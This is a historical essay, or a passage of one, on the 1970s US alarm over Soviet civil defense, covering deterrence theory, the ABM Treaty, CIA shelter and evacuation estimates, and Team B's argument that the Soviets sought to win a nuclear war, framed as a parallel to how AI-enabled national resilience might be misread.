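# The 1970s alarm over Soviet civil defense, and whether AI-enabled resilience could be misread the same way

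## Deterrence by retaliation and why protecting civilians could look like a threat

In the 1970s some American officials and strategists were alarmed by Soviet civil defense, which included shelters, evacuation plans, training courses and protected factories meant to help the country survive a nuclear attack. Civil defense means protecting people, government and the economy without shooting at the attacker. The alarmed group thought the Soviet efforts reflected a war-winning strategy, meaning a plan to fight a nuclear war and emerge stronger than the enemy. Their opponents, some of them inside the same government, saw the program as insurance of doubtful value. The dispute ran through intelligence estimates and White House papers into the early 1980s. A similar dispute may arise if a state uses artificial intelligence (AI) to develop vaccines faster, manage its stockpiles or harden its power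 grid, because a rival could ask what it is preparing for.

A shelter could look threatening under the doctrine American officials held at the time, in which each superpower's safety depended on leaving its own people exposed to attack.

### Assured destruction

The United States relied mainly on the threat of retaliation, rather than on the ability to stop an attack, to protect itself from nuclear missiles. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara gave the standard definition of assured destruction in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967. He defined it as the ability to inflict "unacceptable damage" on an aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike.

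The clause about absorbing a first strike matters most. Weapons that the enemy can destroy on the ground deter nobody, so McNamara counted only what would be left. He listed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 launchers on submarines that were mostly hidden at sea, and about 600 bombers, about 40 percent of them on alert. The alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. Four hundred of these, delivered on the Soviet Union, would kill over a third of its population and destroy half its industry. By that estimate, the United States could lose four-fifths of its alert weapons and still carry out the threat.

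Soviet missiles put Americans in the same position. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson on strategic forces, written for the 1968 budget, estimated that a Soviet attack on both military and urban targets could kill over 100 million Americans, half the population, if the United States went without its planned defenses. A leader on either side who considered striking first had to expect to lose his own society, whether or not he trusted the other side's intentions.

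If one side found a way to protect its cities, its leaders would have less to lose in a war. They could threaten war more believably, and the other side's threat to retaliate would deter them less. Even if the protected side had no wish to attack anyone, its rival would have lost part of what had kept it safe. McNamara made the case against missile defenses to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at the Glassboro summit in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as bemused.

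McNamara's own memorandum also contains a respectable argument for protecting civilians. Deterrence can fail if a crisis escalates or a war in Europe spreads, and a government that has made no preparations then cannot protect its people. McNamara therefore set a second goal alongside assured destruction, which he called damage limiting and which meant reducing the harm an enemy could do. One of the packages he analyzed combined interceptor missiles around 25 cities, better defenses against bombers and an expanded civil defense program. American planners thus grouped shelters with interceptors years before the alarm over Soviet shelters. McNamara rejected only the most ambitious version of damage limiting, which aimed to keep American deaths very low in the heaviest possible attack, however Moscow responded. He thought it would certainly be very expensive and was probably infeasible.

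McNamara told his audience that planners must be conservative about a potential aggressor's capabilities and intentions, and must assume a "worst plausible case". Such a planner assumes that the enemy's protective measures will work and counts only the damage he can be sure of. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for the Senate, pointed out that military calculations counted blast but left out the fires it would start, because fire depends on weather and building materials. The calculations also left out deaths from untreated injuries and economic breakdown. Assured destruction was therefore a minimum estimate, and the real toll would probably have been far higher. Shelters could lower that estimate substantially, but the war would still be a catastrophe.

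### Counterforce, countervalue and two kinds of defense

Strategists distinguish counterforce attacks, which target the enemy's military forces, above all missiles, bombers and submarines, from countervalue attacks, which target the enemy's cities and economy. Assured destruction is a countervalue threat held in reserve. A first-strike capability, as McNamara used the term, is the ability to carry out a counterforce attack that eliminates the other side's means of retaliation.

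The distinction between attacking military forces and attacking civilians is clearer in theory than it would be in practice. OTA reviewed calculations of large counterforce attacks and found that they might kill as many as 20 million people, even though none of the scenarios targeted civilians. Fallout drifts, and some missile fields and bomber bases are near towns.

Defense can be active or passive. Active defense shoots down the attacking missiles or aircraft. Passive defense reduces the damage they do when they arrive, by means such as blast shelters, evacuation and stockpiles of food and medicine. Civil defense is passive defense for the civilian side of a country.

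The damage a country can do in retaliation is roughly the number of warheads it owns, multiplied by the share that survives a first strike, the share of those that get through, and the harm each arriving warhead does. Counterforce weapons reduce the share that survives, active defense reduces the share that gets through, and passive defense reduces the harm per warhead. Because these factors multiply, modest reductions in all three produce a large reduction in total damage.

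Suppose a Soviet first strike destroyed three-quarters of the 2,200 alert weapons in McNamara's figures, and every surviving weapon reached its target. The remaining 550 would exceed the 400 he thought sufficient. But if the Soviet Union had evacuated its cities beforehand, and each weapon killed half as many people as he assumed, the 550 would kill only about as many as 275 would have without evacuation. The United States could then no longer threaten a third of the Soviet population. This estimate is rough, because deaths do not rise in proportion to warheads and a retaliating country could choose other targets. Evacuation would also leave factories in place, so the United States could still threaten Soviet industry, which is why the protection of factories later became a separate dispute.

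### The ABM Treaty and the SALT talks

McNamara's second argument against city defenses, made in the same 1967 speech, was that if the United States built a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive weapons to cancel the advantage (University of Toronto, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). He called this pattern the nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon".

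His memorandum to Johnson contains a worked example from the American side. He imagined a very extensive Soviet missile defense, which would cost Moscow the equivalent of $25 billion over five years. To keep assured destruction intact against it, he relied on two measures: new Poseidon missiles for the submarines, at $3.2 billion over the same sort of period, and decoys and similar aids for Minuteman, at about $0.2 billion. The answer cost roughly a seventh of the defense it defeated. (The comparison flatters the offense somewhat, because the United States had already paid for the submarines and silos.)

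The two governments discussed the matter in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which led to agreements in 1972 and a second treaty, SALT II, in 1979. The best-known result was the 1972 Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems, or ABM Treaty, in which each side promised not to defend its whole territory against missiles. Each could keep two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at either. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that each country thereby left the other's missiles able to get through. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

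The treaty defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". Shelters, evacuation plans and hardened factories do not counter missiles in flight, and the treaty did not restrict them. Each side could still use these passive measures to reduce a vulnerability that it had agreed not to reduce with active defenses.

The 1972 SALT agreements also did not limit multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. The Soviet Union first deployed missiles with MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), a study of Soviet missile records, describes the fear this caused in Washington. By the late 1970s, people commonly claimed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to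 destroy about 90 percent of American land-based missiles by firing 210 of its own 1,400.

The records that Podvig used do not support the claim. In Soviet tests, the improved missiles of the late 1970s had an accuracy of 350 to 400 meters, while American intelligence had estimated 220 to 280. He estimates that the Soviet force barely reached the feared capability in 1991. Analysts in 1978 did not have these records. Anyone who believed in the missile threat had reason to look more closely at the shelters, because a first strike and a protected population would both reduce the damage the Soviet Union could expect from American retaliation.

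### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best known account of the general problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, whereas a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. Other states faced much the same threat whether or not Britain intended it.

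Misreading makes this problem worse, because a government sure of its own good intentions tends to assume that others can see them, and so takes their objections as proof of bad faith. Jervis cites Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1949 that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues.

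Two variables, in Jervis's account, decide how severe the dilemma is.

The first is whether the offense or the defense has the advantage, which he divides into two questions. One is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defensive forces to offset a dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. The other is whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to strike first or to absorb an attack. When defense is cheap and waiting is safe, each side can answer the other's buildup with a smaller one, and the arms race subsides. When striking first has the advantage, even a peaceful state feels pressure to strike.

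The second variable is whether defensive weapons and policies can be told from offensive ones. A fortress cannot be used to invade a neighbor, so a state that relies on fortresses makes itself safer without making others less safe. Most weapons are harder to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield, even though such missiles look purely defensive. Jervis combined the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

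| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offense and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible ways to be secure |
| **Offense and defense can be told apart** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; an aggressor's weapons give warning | Doubly stable |

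Nuclear weapons change which weapons count as offensive or defensive. No state can keep the missiles out, but a force that can survive a first strike and retaliate protects its owner almost as well as a defense that could, and at low cost. Jervis argues that a threat against cities is then defensive, because a state can credibly carry it out only in reply to an attack on itself or its closest allies, while protecting cities becomes offensive. "In the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense," he writes, and he lists both passive and active defense among the ways a state could take its population "out of hostage". Hardening a missile silo is still defensive, because it protects the power to retaliate without making a first strike easier.

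The classification holds only if both sides believe that retaliation keeps them safe, and if the protection works or the leaders who might gamble on it at least believe it does. OTA doubted the effectiveness of shelters and evacuation, which would depend on the enemy's targeting, the events before the attack and "sheer luck". People who reached safety would then need food, water, medical care and order until production restarted.

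A shelter harms nobody, and its owner may hope never to use it, but it can also make starting a war less dangerous for that owner. The Soviet case did not create this puzzle, and theory alone cannot solve it. Jervis notes that criminals wear bulletproof vests as well as policemen. He also recalls that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected Germany's new western fortifications to change how the countries of Central Europe behaved, once they realized that France could no longer march into Germany.

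In his argument, resilience can likewise either reduce tension or increase it. A state that can survive being cheated or attacked need not react to every ambiguous sign of a threat. But a state that would lose little if peace collapsed leaves its rivals "few hostages for its good behavior", so they become apprehensive and arm.

Evacuation also creates a timing problem because it works only if it happens before an attack. A government that wants to protect its people this way has to move them during the crisis, where its rival can see. The rival might conclude that the evacuating country was about to attack, and raise the alert of its own forces. American critics judged the purpose of Soviet shelters by considering them alongside Soviet missiles and military writings. Whether any outward sign can distinguish protection against an attack from preparation to start a war is a harder question.

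### Chronology of the alarm, 1971 to 1983

- Early 1970s: The Soviet military took control of the country's civil defense organization, whose work had quickened since the late 1960s.
- May 1972: Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow.
- 1976: A panel of outside experts known as Team B challenged official estimates of Soviet strategic aims. In November the intelligence agencies issued their first interagency memorandum on the subject, *Soviet Civil Defense* (1976).
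- July 1977: The White House sent the secretaries of state and defense, the Joint Chiefs and the head of central intelligence a memorandum on a *US-Soviet Civil Defense Working Group* (1977).
- October 1977: Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council staff summarized a second interagency study, by then a draft of some 350 pages, in *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977). He reported general agreement on the key points, except from the State Department, which took a more relaxed view.
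- July 1978: The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) put an unclassified assessment before the public. It estimated Soviet deaths and injuries at well over 100 million with a few hours' preparation and in the low tens of millions with a week or more, and judged that the program would not embolden Moscow to run a higher risk of nuclear attack.
- 1979: OTA published its study in May. The two governments concluded SALT II the same year, over the objections of American critics who thought it preserved a Soviet advantage in large missiles.
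- December 1983: A further interagency memorandum, *Soviet Wartime Management* (1983), dealt with civil defense as a means of keeping the Soviet leadership functioning in wartime.

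## What the Soviet Union built, and what it left undone

In the 1970s Soviet civil defense was a branch of the Ministry of Defense, led by a general in Moscow, with staffs in every province, city and important factory. The Soviet Union founded its first civil defense agency in 1932, before the atomic bomb existed, out of concern about air raids. In *Themes in Soviet Civil Defense Propaganda*, US Army major John Banks (1980) traces the later compulsory training to a wartime decree of mid-1941, which required all men from 16 to 60 and all women from 18 to 50 to train in defense against air attack.

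### Military control

The interior ministry ran civil defense until July 1961, when the Communist Party and the government created a national organization called Civil Defense of the USSR, under Marshal V. I. Chuykov. In 1971 the Ministry of Defense absorbed it completely, and in mid-1972 Colonel General A. T. Altunin took command as a deputy minister.

The head of every Soviet institution, such as a factory director, was also its "chief of civil defense". Full-time staffs worked under these chiefs in each republic, province, city and district, and at significant enterprises. Plans were passed up through the same levels. A factory decided which of its workers were essential, where the others and their families would go, and how it would convert to war production. The city combined these plans with those of its fire, medical and engineering services. The CIA and the other agencies that wrote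 the 1976 memorandum thought military control had made the organization more effective, but they could not tell how good its planning was.

American estimates of the full-time Soviet civil defense staff rose from at least 50,000 in 1976 to over 100,000 in 1978 and about 150,000 in 1986. The organization probably grew much less. The 1976 analysts had spent six months on the first detailed review since 1970 and acknowledged major gaps in what they knew. By 1986 the CIA believed the Soviet effort had held steady for ten years. Civilian volunteers brought the 1978 total to more than 16 million people, many of whom took part only as a formality.

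### Leaders first

A Soviet textbook for students listed protecting the population as the first aim of civil defense. In a 1974 article, Altunin instead named the work of the country's leadership, the operations of the armed forces and the functioning of the economy. American analysts inferred from what they could see under construction that the real order of priority was leaders, then essential workers, then everyone else.

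In 1978 the CIA counted about 110,000 people as Soviet leaders. Some 5,000 were national and republic officials, 63,000 ran provinces, cities and urban districts, 2,000 managed key installations, and 40,000 belonged to the civil defense staffs. The Soviet Union probably had enough space in hardened command posts for nearly all of them, usually with one bunker near the workplace and another outside the city. In 1979 CIA analysts described one such site, the Armenian republic's reserve civil defense headquarters. It was a fenced-off area north of Yerevan, with a command post dug into a cliff above the Razdan River and a second bunker above the first. A direct hit could destroy any of the fixed leadership shelters the analysts had identified.

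The biggest upward revision in the 1986 update concerned these leaders. The CIA now estimated that the Soviet government gave top priority to protecting about 179,000 officials, and that it had more than 1,000 wartime sites outside the cities, about 275 of them vital to running a war. Analysts described an enormous system of deep complexes under Moscow, joined by public and special subway lines, and identified deep facilities connected to the subways of several other major cities.

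Soviet builders had worked on the Moscow system for 35 years, so a large part of it must have existed when the 1978 assessment appeared. American knowledge had changed more than Soviet policy. The purpose of the bunkers remained open to argument, because a government needs surviving commanders both to order retaliation and to fight a long war.

### Counting places in the shelters

A blast shelter has to withstand the pressure wave of an explosion, while a fallout shelter only has to keep out radiation from radioactive dust. In 1978 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had more than 15,000 blast-resistant shelters, which could protect 10 to 20 million people, or roughly 10 to 20 percent of those living in cities of more than 100,000.

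The estimate of shelter capacity ranges from 10 million to 20 million people because Soviet manuals mentioned both 1 square meter and half a square meter per person. Both figures imply about 10 million square meters of floor. The same difference in assumed crowding doubled the estimated share of workers at key industrial installations who could be sheltered, from 12 to 24 percent.

Subways could add to these totals. Moscow's 92 underground stations and their tunnels might hold 17 to 34 percent of the city's people. The analysts left subways out of the national count because the government might need the trains for evacuation and nobody knew whether the tunnels had air and water systems fit for a long stay.

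They were confident that further study would raise their count of shelters. They also projected that if the Soviet Union kept building shelters at the pace it had set since 1968, it could shelter 15 to 30 percent of its city dwellers by 1985. The number of city dwellers without shelter would still rise because the cities were growing.

The 1986 update did not support the forecast. The CIA estimated that 11.2 percent of the urban population had a shelter place in 1984, and expected only 11.5 percent to have one by 1994.

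Some of the gap comes from a change in the cities counted. The 1978 estimate covered cities of more than 100,000 people, while the 1986 one also included towns down to 25,000, which had fewer shelters for their size. In 1986 there was shelter space for 16.9 percent of people in cities of more than a million, 9.3 percent in those between 100,000 and a million, and 8.4 percent in the smaller towns. Leaving out the smaller towns would raise the average, but not to 15 percent, because that would require three-quarters of the people in the larger cities to live in cities of over a million, and fewer than half did. The analysts also gave a single figure in 1986. If they assumed the tighter half-meter allowance, their figure should be compared with the upper forecast of 30 percent, which makes the shortfall larger.

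The forecast was wrong mainly because it assumed that a burst of shelter construction would continue at the same pace. Construction had picked up sharply in the late 1960s and early 1970s, then leveled off in the mid-1970s. Newer shelters appeared to be smaller, and fewer went up in residential areas. By the 1980s, new shelter places were barely keeping ahead of population growth.

### What the archives add

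After the Soviet Union collapsed, historians could compare these estimates with Soviet records. Edward Geist's *Armageddon Insurance* (2019) compares the two superpowers' civil defense programs using documents from archives in the United States, Russia and Ukraine. *My Article on Soviet Civil Defense in the Journal of Cold War* (2012), a post on his blog Sovietologist, summarizes his earlier article on Soviet shelter construction from 1953 to 1962. Shelters existed in significant numbers and took most of the civil defense budget in those years, but they were too few and technically too weak to protect the population from an all-out American thermonuclear attack.

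American observers drew a different account from published Soviet manuals. Banks, for example, wrote that Soviet leaders stopped relying on shelters in the mid-1950s and turned to evacuation, but Geist's records show that most of the money still went into shelters. Both can be true, because an evacuation plan costs little until it is carried out.

Geist also collected shelter counts for individual cities in *How Many Bomb Shelters Were There in the USSR?* (2010), published on Sovietologist. Moscow had more than 7,000, St. Petersburg 4,003, Tula about 300 and Tver about 200. Based on these figures and his archival work, he judged the American estimate of 11.2 percent approximately correct.

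The counts also suggest that the analysts reached a good estimate partly by luck. Those four cities had about 11,500 shelters, while the CIA estimated in 1978 that the whole country had little more than 15,000. But Tula's shelters held around 330 people each, and the CIA's lower estimate implies an average of nearly 670. American analysts may have missed many small shelters and overestimated the size of the typical one, and the two errors partly canceled out. This is an inference from a few cities, and the Russian lists date from long after 1978 and may include later or weaker shelters.

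Many of the shelters have since been put to other uses. The Moscow Times' *Amid Ukraine War, Kremlin Orders Nationwide Bomb Shelter Overhaul* (2023) describes Soviet-era shelters that owners had sold or rented out. That year, officials in the northern city of Petrozavodsk told the public its shelters could hold one-eighth of the residents.

### Emptying the cities

Shelters could hold only a small part of the urban population, so the rest would have to leave. According to Leon Goure's RAND study *Soviet Civil Defense Revisited, 1966-1969* (1969), the Soviet Union could afford special shelters only for workers in critical services, and its plan for everyone else relied on several days' warning.

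Soviet writers called this time of warning, when tension was high and war seemed likely, the "special period". The government would announce the evacuation through the mass media, and people would have a few hours to get ready. They would report to a factory, office, school or station, then board a bus or train or start walking. According to OTA, each city resident had an assigned area on a collective farm, and farmers had lists of the people they were to take in.

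Essential workers would leave the city but stay within commuting distance. At plants that kept running, one shift would work near a blast shelter while the other rested outside the city. Everyone else would travel up to 300 kilometers. The CIA calculated that evacuation would take one to four days by vehicle, and a week or more on foot for the larger cities. It estimated that most of the urban population could probably be out in two or three days. By 1986 the CIA believed that the plans might cover 331 cities and 92 million people, 88 percent of those cities' residents.

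These times came from calculations. In 1978 the CIA had no evidence that any large Soviet city had practiced an evacuation by actually moving people. It knew of small evacuations and of many exercises that mainly involved civil defense staffs. A rehearsal that moved several hundred thousand people would have been hard to hide from foreign diplomats and satellites, so the lack of evidence probably means that none took place. Staff exercises could test the telephone lines and the lists, but not how many trains would arrive or what families would do when ordered to leave.

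From the late 1960s, Soviet military writers warned that an attack might come with little notice, and in 1974 Altunin called shelters the "principal means of protection". Even so, the CIA and its partners concluded in 1976 that the plan for people without essential jobs depended heavily on evacuation. The CIA later added that the Soviet government would probably hesitate to empty its cities unless it was convinced that war was very likely, because an evacuation would disrupt the economy and might provoke an American strike. The government might try to gain time by moving some people quietly, such as by sending children away under the pretext of summer camp.

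In 1976 American analysts had no evidence that Soviet evacuation areas held stocks of essential supplies. They had found 36 bunkered grain stores, which held a small fraction of the grain kept above ground outside the cities. Most evacuees would have sheltered at first in reinforced basements and the inner rooms of village houses.

In a comment below his 2010 post, Geist described a much larger rural program, citing a Soviet article that reported builders were adding 4 to 5 million fallout-shelter places a year in the countryside in the 1970s. Even at that rate, building places for 92 million evacuees would have taken about twenty years, not counting places for the villagers. A Soviet publication had reason to report a favorable number, and nobody appears to have checked it on the ground.

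### Compulsory lessons and an indifferent public

Civil defense training was compulsory, and nearly every Soviet citizen encountered it at school or work. In 1969 the CIA's *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs* described an effort to give more than 10 million people about 20 hours of instruction each year, far more than planners were considering for the United States. It also noted that the Soviet Union did not appear to have stocked its shelters on a large scale, and that officials advised people to buy a few days' food and keep it at home. By the mid-1970s training concentrated on the staffs and volunteer units that would do rescue and repair work.

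Soviet citizens attended civil defense lectures and exercises, but the CIA reported in 1978 that much of the public was apathetic and doubted it could survive a nuclear war. Factory officials were reluctant to spare workers and materials. Eight years later the CIA found little change. Citizens paid scant attention to the lectures and treated exercises as a chance to socialize. In 1984 Altunin approved tighter standards for the volunteer units, which suggests he knew of the problem. The analysts thought most people would follow orders in a crisis anyway, though no crisis had tested this.

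Training also had a political purpose. Banks studied articles and speeches written mainly for civil defense volunteers and found repeated calls for vigilance and confidence in the regime, along with warnings about foreign aggressors. He found very little on civil defense in general newspapers, which would be odd if the leadership was urgently preparing the whole population for war. Compulsory lessons could therefore continue for years for political reasons, whether or not anyone expected them to work.

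### Rubles and dollars

The CIA could not estimate the total cost of the program, so it estimated only the cost of paying full-time staff, running military civil defense units, and building blast shelters. In 1976 these cost about 400 million rubles, less than 1 percent of estimated Soviet defense spending. The same activities would have cost about $2 billion in the United States.

Labor accounts for most of the difference. It made up about 40 percent of the ruble cost, or 160 million rubles, but about 70 percent of the dollar cost, or $1.4 billion, because the dollar estimate priced low-paid Soviet personnel at American wages. Each ruble spent on people became almost $9, compared with about $2.50 for each ruble spent on everything else. The dollar figure shows the program's size in familiar terms, but the ruble figure better indicates how much the Soviet leadership was giving up for the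 program, and so how much it cared about it.

The 1986 update covered slightly more costs, adding the construction and upkeep of facilities for the military units. The CIA estimated the 1984 cost at 470 million rubles, again under 1 percent of the defense budget, or $4.5 billion in American prices. The dollar cost had more than doubled, while the ruble cost had risen by less than a fifth. Some of the dollar increase must reflect higher American pay and prices, and some must reflect the larger estimate of staff.

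Both totals were minimum estimates that left out stockpiles and the working time civilians spent in training. The 1986 list also had no separate entry for the deep complexes under Moscow, which must have been expensive. If the CIA did not count them, both the true cost and the share spent on protecting leaders were higher.

Geist traces the uneven result to domestic politics. In a Stanford talk summarized in CISAC's *Armageddon Insurance* (2014), he argued that both superpowers' civil defense policies came out of power struggles between institutions pursuing their own interests, sometimes in direct contradiction to official strategy. On his blog, he attributed the Soviet program more to institutional interests and bureaucratic inertia than to any overall strategy. His account fits a program that kept its staff and compulsory lessons for decades but never rehearsed evacuating a large city.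 It fits the bunkers for leaders less well, since the state prioritized them and built them steadily for 35 years.

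## How American critics inferred a war-winning strategy

The Americans who raised the alarm saw the Soviet staffs, bunkers and compulsory lessons as parts of one plan. Their argument had five steps. First, Soviet manuals described a large program of shelters, evacuation and training. Second, the program existed much as the manuals described it. Third, it would save most of the population in a nuclear war. Fourth, Soviet leaders believed that it would. Fifth, this belief would lead them to take more risks in a crisis.

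The evidence grew weaker with each step of the critics' argument. Satellites could photograph shelters, but critics inferred Soviet beliefs from speeches, military journals and reasoning about why anyone would build shelters.

The people who made the argument had ties to one another. Leon Goure had written about Soviet civil defense at RAND since 1960. *The role of civil defense in Soviet strategy* (1963), one of his papers, already tied the program to surviving a long war and winning nuclear superiority during it. He returned to the theme in his 1976 book, *War Survival in Soviet Strategy*. Foy Kohler, a former ambassador, wrote the book's foreword and advised Team B, a panel of outside experts. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who had left the SALT delegation in 1974, also advised the panel and published his own warning in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. Major General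 George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, was one of the experts who briefed the panel. Its leader, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, made the case publicly in a July 1977 *Commentary* article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a ...". That year he also wrote a paper for the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for a stronger American defense.

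A newspaper reader could have seen each of these people make the same claim and taken it for several independent findings. Much of their case came from the same few Soviet texts.

### From the manuals to the program

Goure based his 1960 study on the many Soviet publications about the program. Time's *Shelters on the Other Side* described most of his evidence as a torrent of pamphlets, charts and decrees, issued through a society of 22 million members that also taught shooting and parachute jumping. One of the main texts was Egorov, Shlyakhov and Alabin's *Civil Defense* (1970), a university textbook whose second edition ran to 500,000 copies. In the foreword they blamed the arms race and "the aggressive policy of the imperialist states" for the need to improve civil defense. Their definition of civil defense listed protecting the population first, then keeping the economy working in wartime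 and doing rescue and repair work if the enemy used weapons of mass destruction.

That definition does not mention starting or winning a war, but American readers inferred more from such books. In *Civil Defense*, a column on the American edition of a Soviet manual, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly told readers that the Soviets were thinking about how to fight, win and survive a nuclear war.

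But a manual's instruction that every worker should have a place in a shelter or a seat on a train is not evidence that anyone has dug the shelter or found the train. This was the simplest objection in a debate that was well under way by 1978, when the journalist Fred Kaplan and William Kincade, the former staff director of a congressional committee on defense production, both published critiques of the alarm. The Soviet press supplied evidence for the objection. Time quoted a Soviet newspaper on trainees who sat next to the exit looking bored, and on others who told their instructors that there was no place to hide from an atomic explosion anyway.

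Team B did not rely on manuals alone. The director of central intelligence had set up the team as an experiment in competing analysis. He gave it the data behind the National Intelligence Estimates, the government's joint assessments of Soviet strategic forces, and asked whether the same data could support a more threatening conclusion. The team's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), cites satellite photographs and the accounts of recent emigrants. Some of the photographs had been in the files for years before anyone used them to measure civil defense. They showed new shelters in built-up areas. An interagency group had also found several hundred industrial sites with protection for workers that might withstand blast pressures of 70 to 100 pounds per square inch.

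These findings hold up well. The official counts of 1978 confirmed that the Soviet Union had thousands of blast shelters. The evidence for evacuation, on which most city dwellers depended, was much weaker. Team B reported that Soviet training included "practice evacuations of heavily populated areas". Goure, who had every reason to report such exercises, wrote in his book that the Soviet Union had not held a large-scale evacuation exercise for an entire city. Both statements can be true if Team B meant the small evacuations that the CIA also knew about.

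The critics also took Soviet spending as a sign that the program was serious. Nitze, citing a newspaper article by the physicist Eugene Wigner, compared Soviet spending of about $1 billion a year with about $80 million in the United States. Goure and Team B also used the $1 billion figure. Raymond Garthoff (1977), reviewing *War Survival in Soviet Strategy*, divided it by the Soviet population and got about $4 a person. That was slightly less than Sweden and West Germany spent per person, and far less than Switzerland did.

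Garthoff's comparison weakens any inference from spending alone, since nobody thought the Swiss were preparing to win a nuclear war. Those who were alarmed could reply that Switzerland had no missiles. Team B told readers to view shelters "in combination with active strategic defenses and strategic attack forces", and did not claim that they proved anything by themselves. It accused the official estimates of judging each Soviet program separately and so missing their combined effect. But if the argument depends mostly on the missiles, the shelters add less to it than the alarm about them implied.

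### Saving most of the population

Nitze reported that, according to the Soviet civil defense manual issued in 1969 and 1970, civilian casualties would be held to 5 to 8 percent of the urban population, or 3 to 4 percent of the whole population, even after a direct American attack on Soviet cities. With about 250 million people in the Soviet Union, that meant 8 to 10 million casualties. *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), the Joint Committee on Defense Production's record of an April 1976 hearing, reprints his article beside his testimony.

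Team B cited the same 5 to 8 percent figure from the 1969 manual and described the Soviet goal as fewer than 10 million casualties. It added that analyses by the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, supported the view that this goal was feasible. The report does not describe those analyses, so it is unclear how many American weapons they assumed or whether they assumed the cities had been evacuated.

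At the hearing, Nitze cited evidence from the American survey of bombing in the Second World War, which he had helped direct and which included a study of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Few people in those cities had used the crude shelters, he testified, but most of those who did survived, even directly under the explosion, and trains were running through Hiroshima two days after the bombing. The survey had found that evacuation, warning and shelters could cut civilian casualties to one-twentieth or less. Nitze saw no sign that the physics had changed much, and noted that the most numerous American warhead, carried on Poseidon submarines, had less than twice the effective power of the bombs dropped on Japan.

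The comparison is fair for one shelter and one warhead of that size, but much less useful for a whole country. Hiroshima suffered one explosion, and the rest of Japan could still send trains and help. A Soviet city might have faced several warheads, some of them far larger, while every other large city was under similar attack.

Besides Nitze, the witnesses were the physicists Richard Garwin and Wolfgang Panofsky and the strategist Herman Kahn, who directed the Hudson Institute. Kahn ended by saying he thought all four agreed that it was very hard to protect people in cities from a surprise attack aimed at them, and that a successful evacuation would save a great many lives at low cost. Nitze and his opponents therefore disagreed about whether an evacuation would succeed.

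*The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense* (Weinstein 1983), a later study for the US Army War College, lists many reasons evacuation could fail. Soviet plans required some 17 million city dwellers to walk 30 miles and then build their own shelters, and nobody had explained how small children, the old and the sick would do this while carrying two weeks of food and water. Mud made many roads nearly impassable in spring and autumn. Most railways had a single track, and the army would want the trains. Even T. K. Jones, who was prominent among those alarmed by Soviet civil defense and known for his tests on protecting factory machinery, conceded that shelters inside cities could do little against an attack designed to kill the population.

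Team B saw "no reason to believe the Soviets will not achieve their civil defense goal" if their efforts continued. A page or two earlier, it had criticized the official 1974 estimate for stating that Soviet civil defense could not prevent massive casualties, arguing that no serious study supported the statement. It had also complained that the US government had made no concerted effort to study the Soviet program. That complaint was reasonable, but the lack of studies weakened Team B's own forecast as much as the official one.

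By 1978, a National Security Council study, Presidential Review Memorandum 32 (PRM-32), had estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the Soviet population would survive the immediate effects of an all-out nuclear exchange if the evacuation succeeded. The critics were right that most people might live through the first weeks. But the study also put immediate Soviet deaths at 23 to 50 million. That is at least twice the total in the Soviet manual, which counted casualties, a word that normally includes the injured.

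### What Soviet leaders were thought to believe

The strongest version of the alarmed case, made by Nitze, did not depend on the manual being right. He allowed that the Soviets might well overestimate their civil defense, but he was concerned that for twenty years or more they had acted on the assumption that nuclear war could happen and that their country could survive it. A leader's belief that his people are safe may make him just as dangerous even if it is wrong.

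Nitze based his case that Soviet leaders held this belief on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, during which he had served in the Pentagon. He thought they must have asked their generals how a nuclear exchange would end, heard that the United States would come out ahead, and decided never to be in that position again. The new missiles that appeared from 1971 fitted such a decision, but he acknowledged that "one cannot prove that this was the Soviet reasoning." He also thought the Soviets still disagreed among themselves about whether they could obtain a war-winning capability, which he defined as a position so superior that one side could destroy the other's ability to make war without suffering comparable damage.

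Team B was more certain. Its main criticism of the official estimates was that they relied on "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. In its view, analysts supposed that the Kremlin regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide because Americans did. Earlier estimates had mentioned public apathy, tight resources and a probable Soviet awareness that civil defense could not work. Team B pointed out that many Americans held these opinions about their own civil defense.

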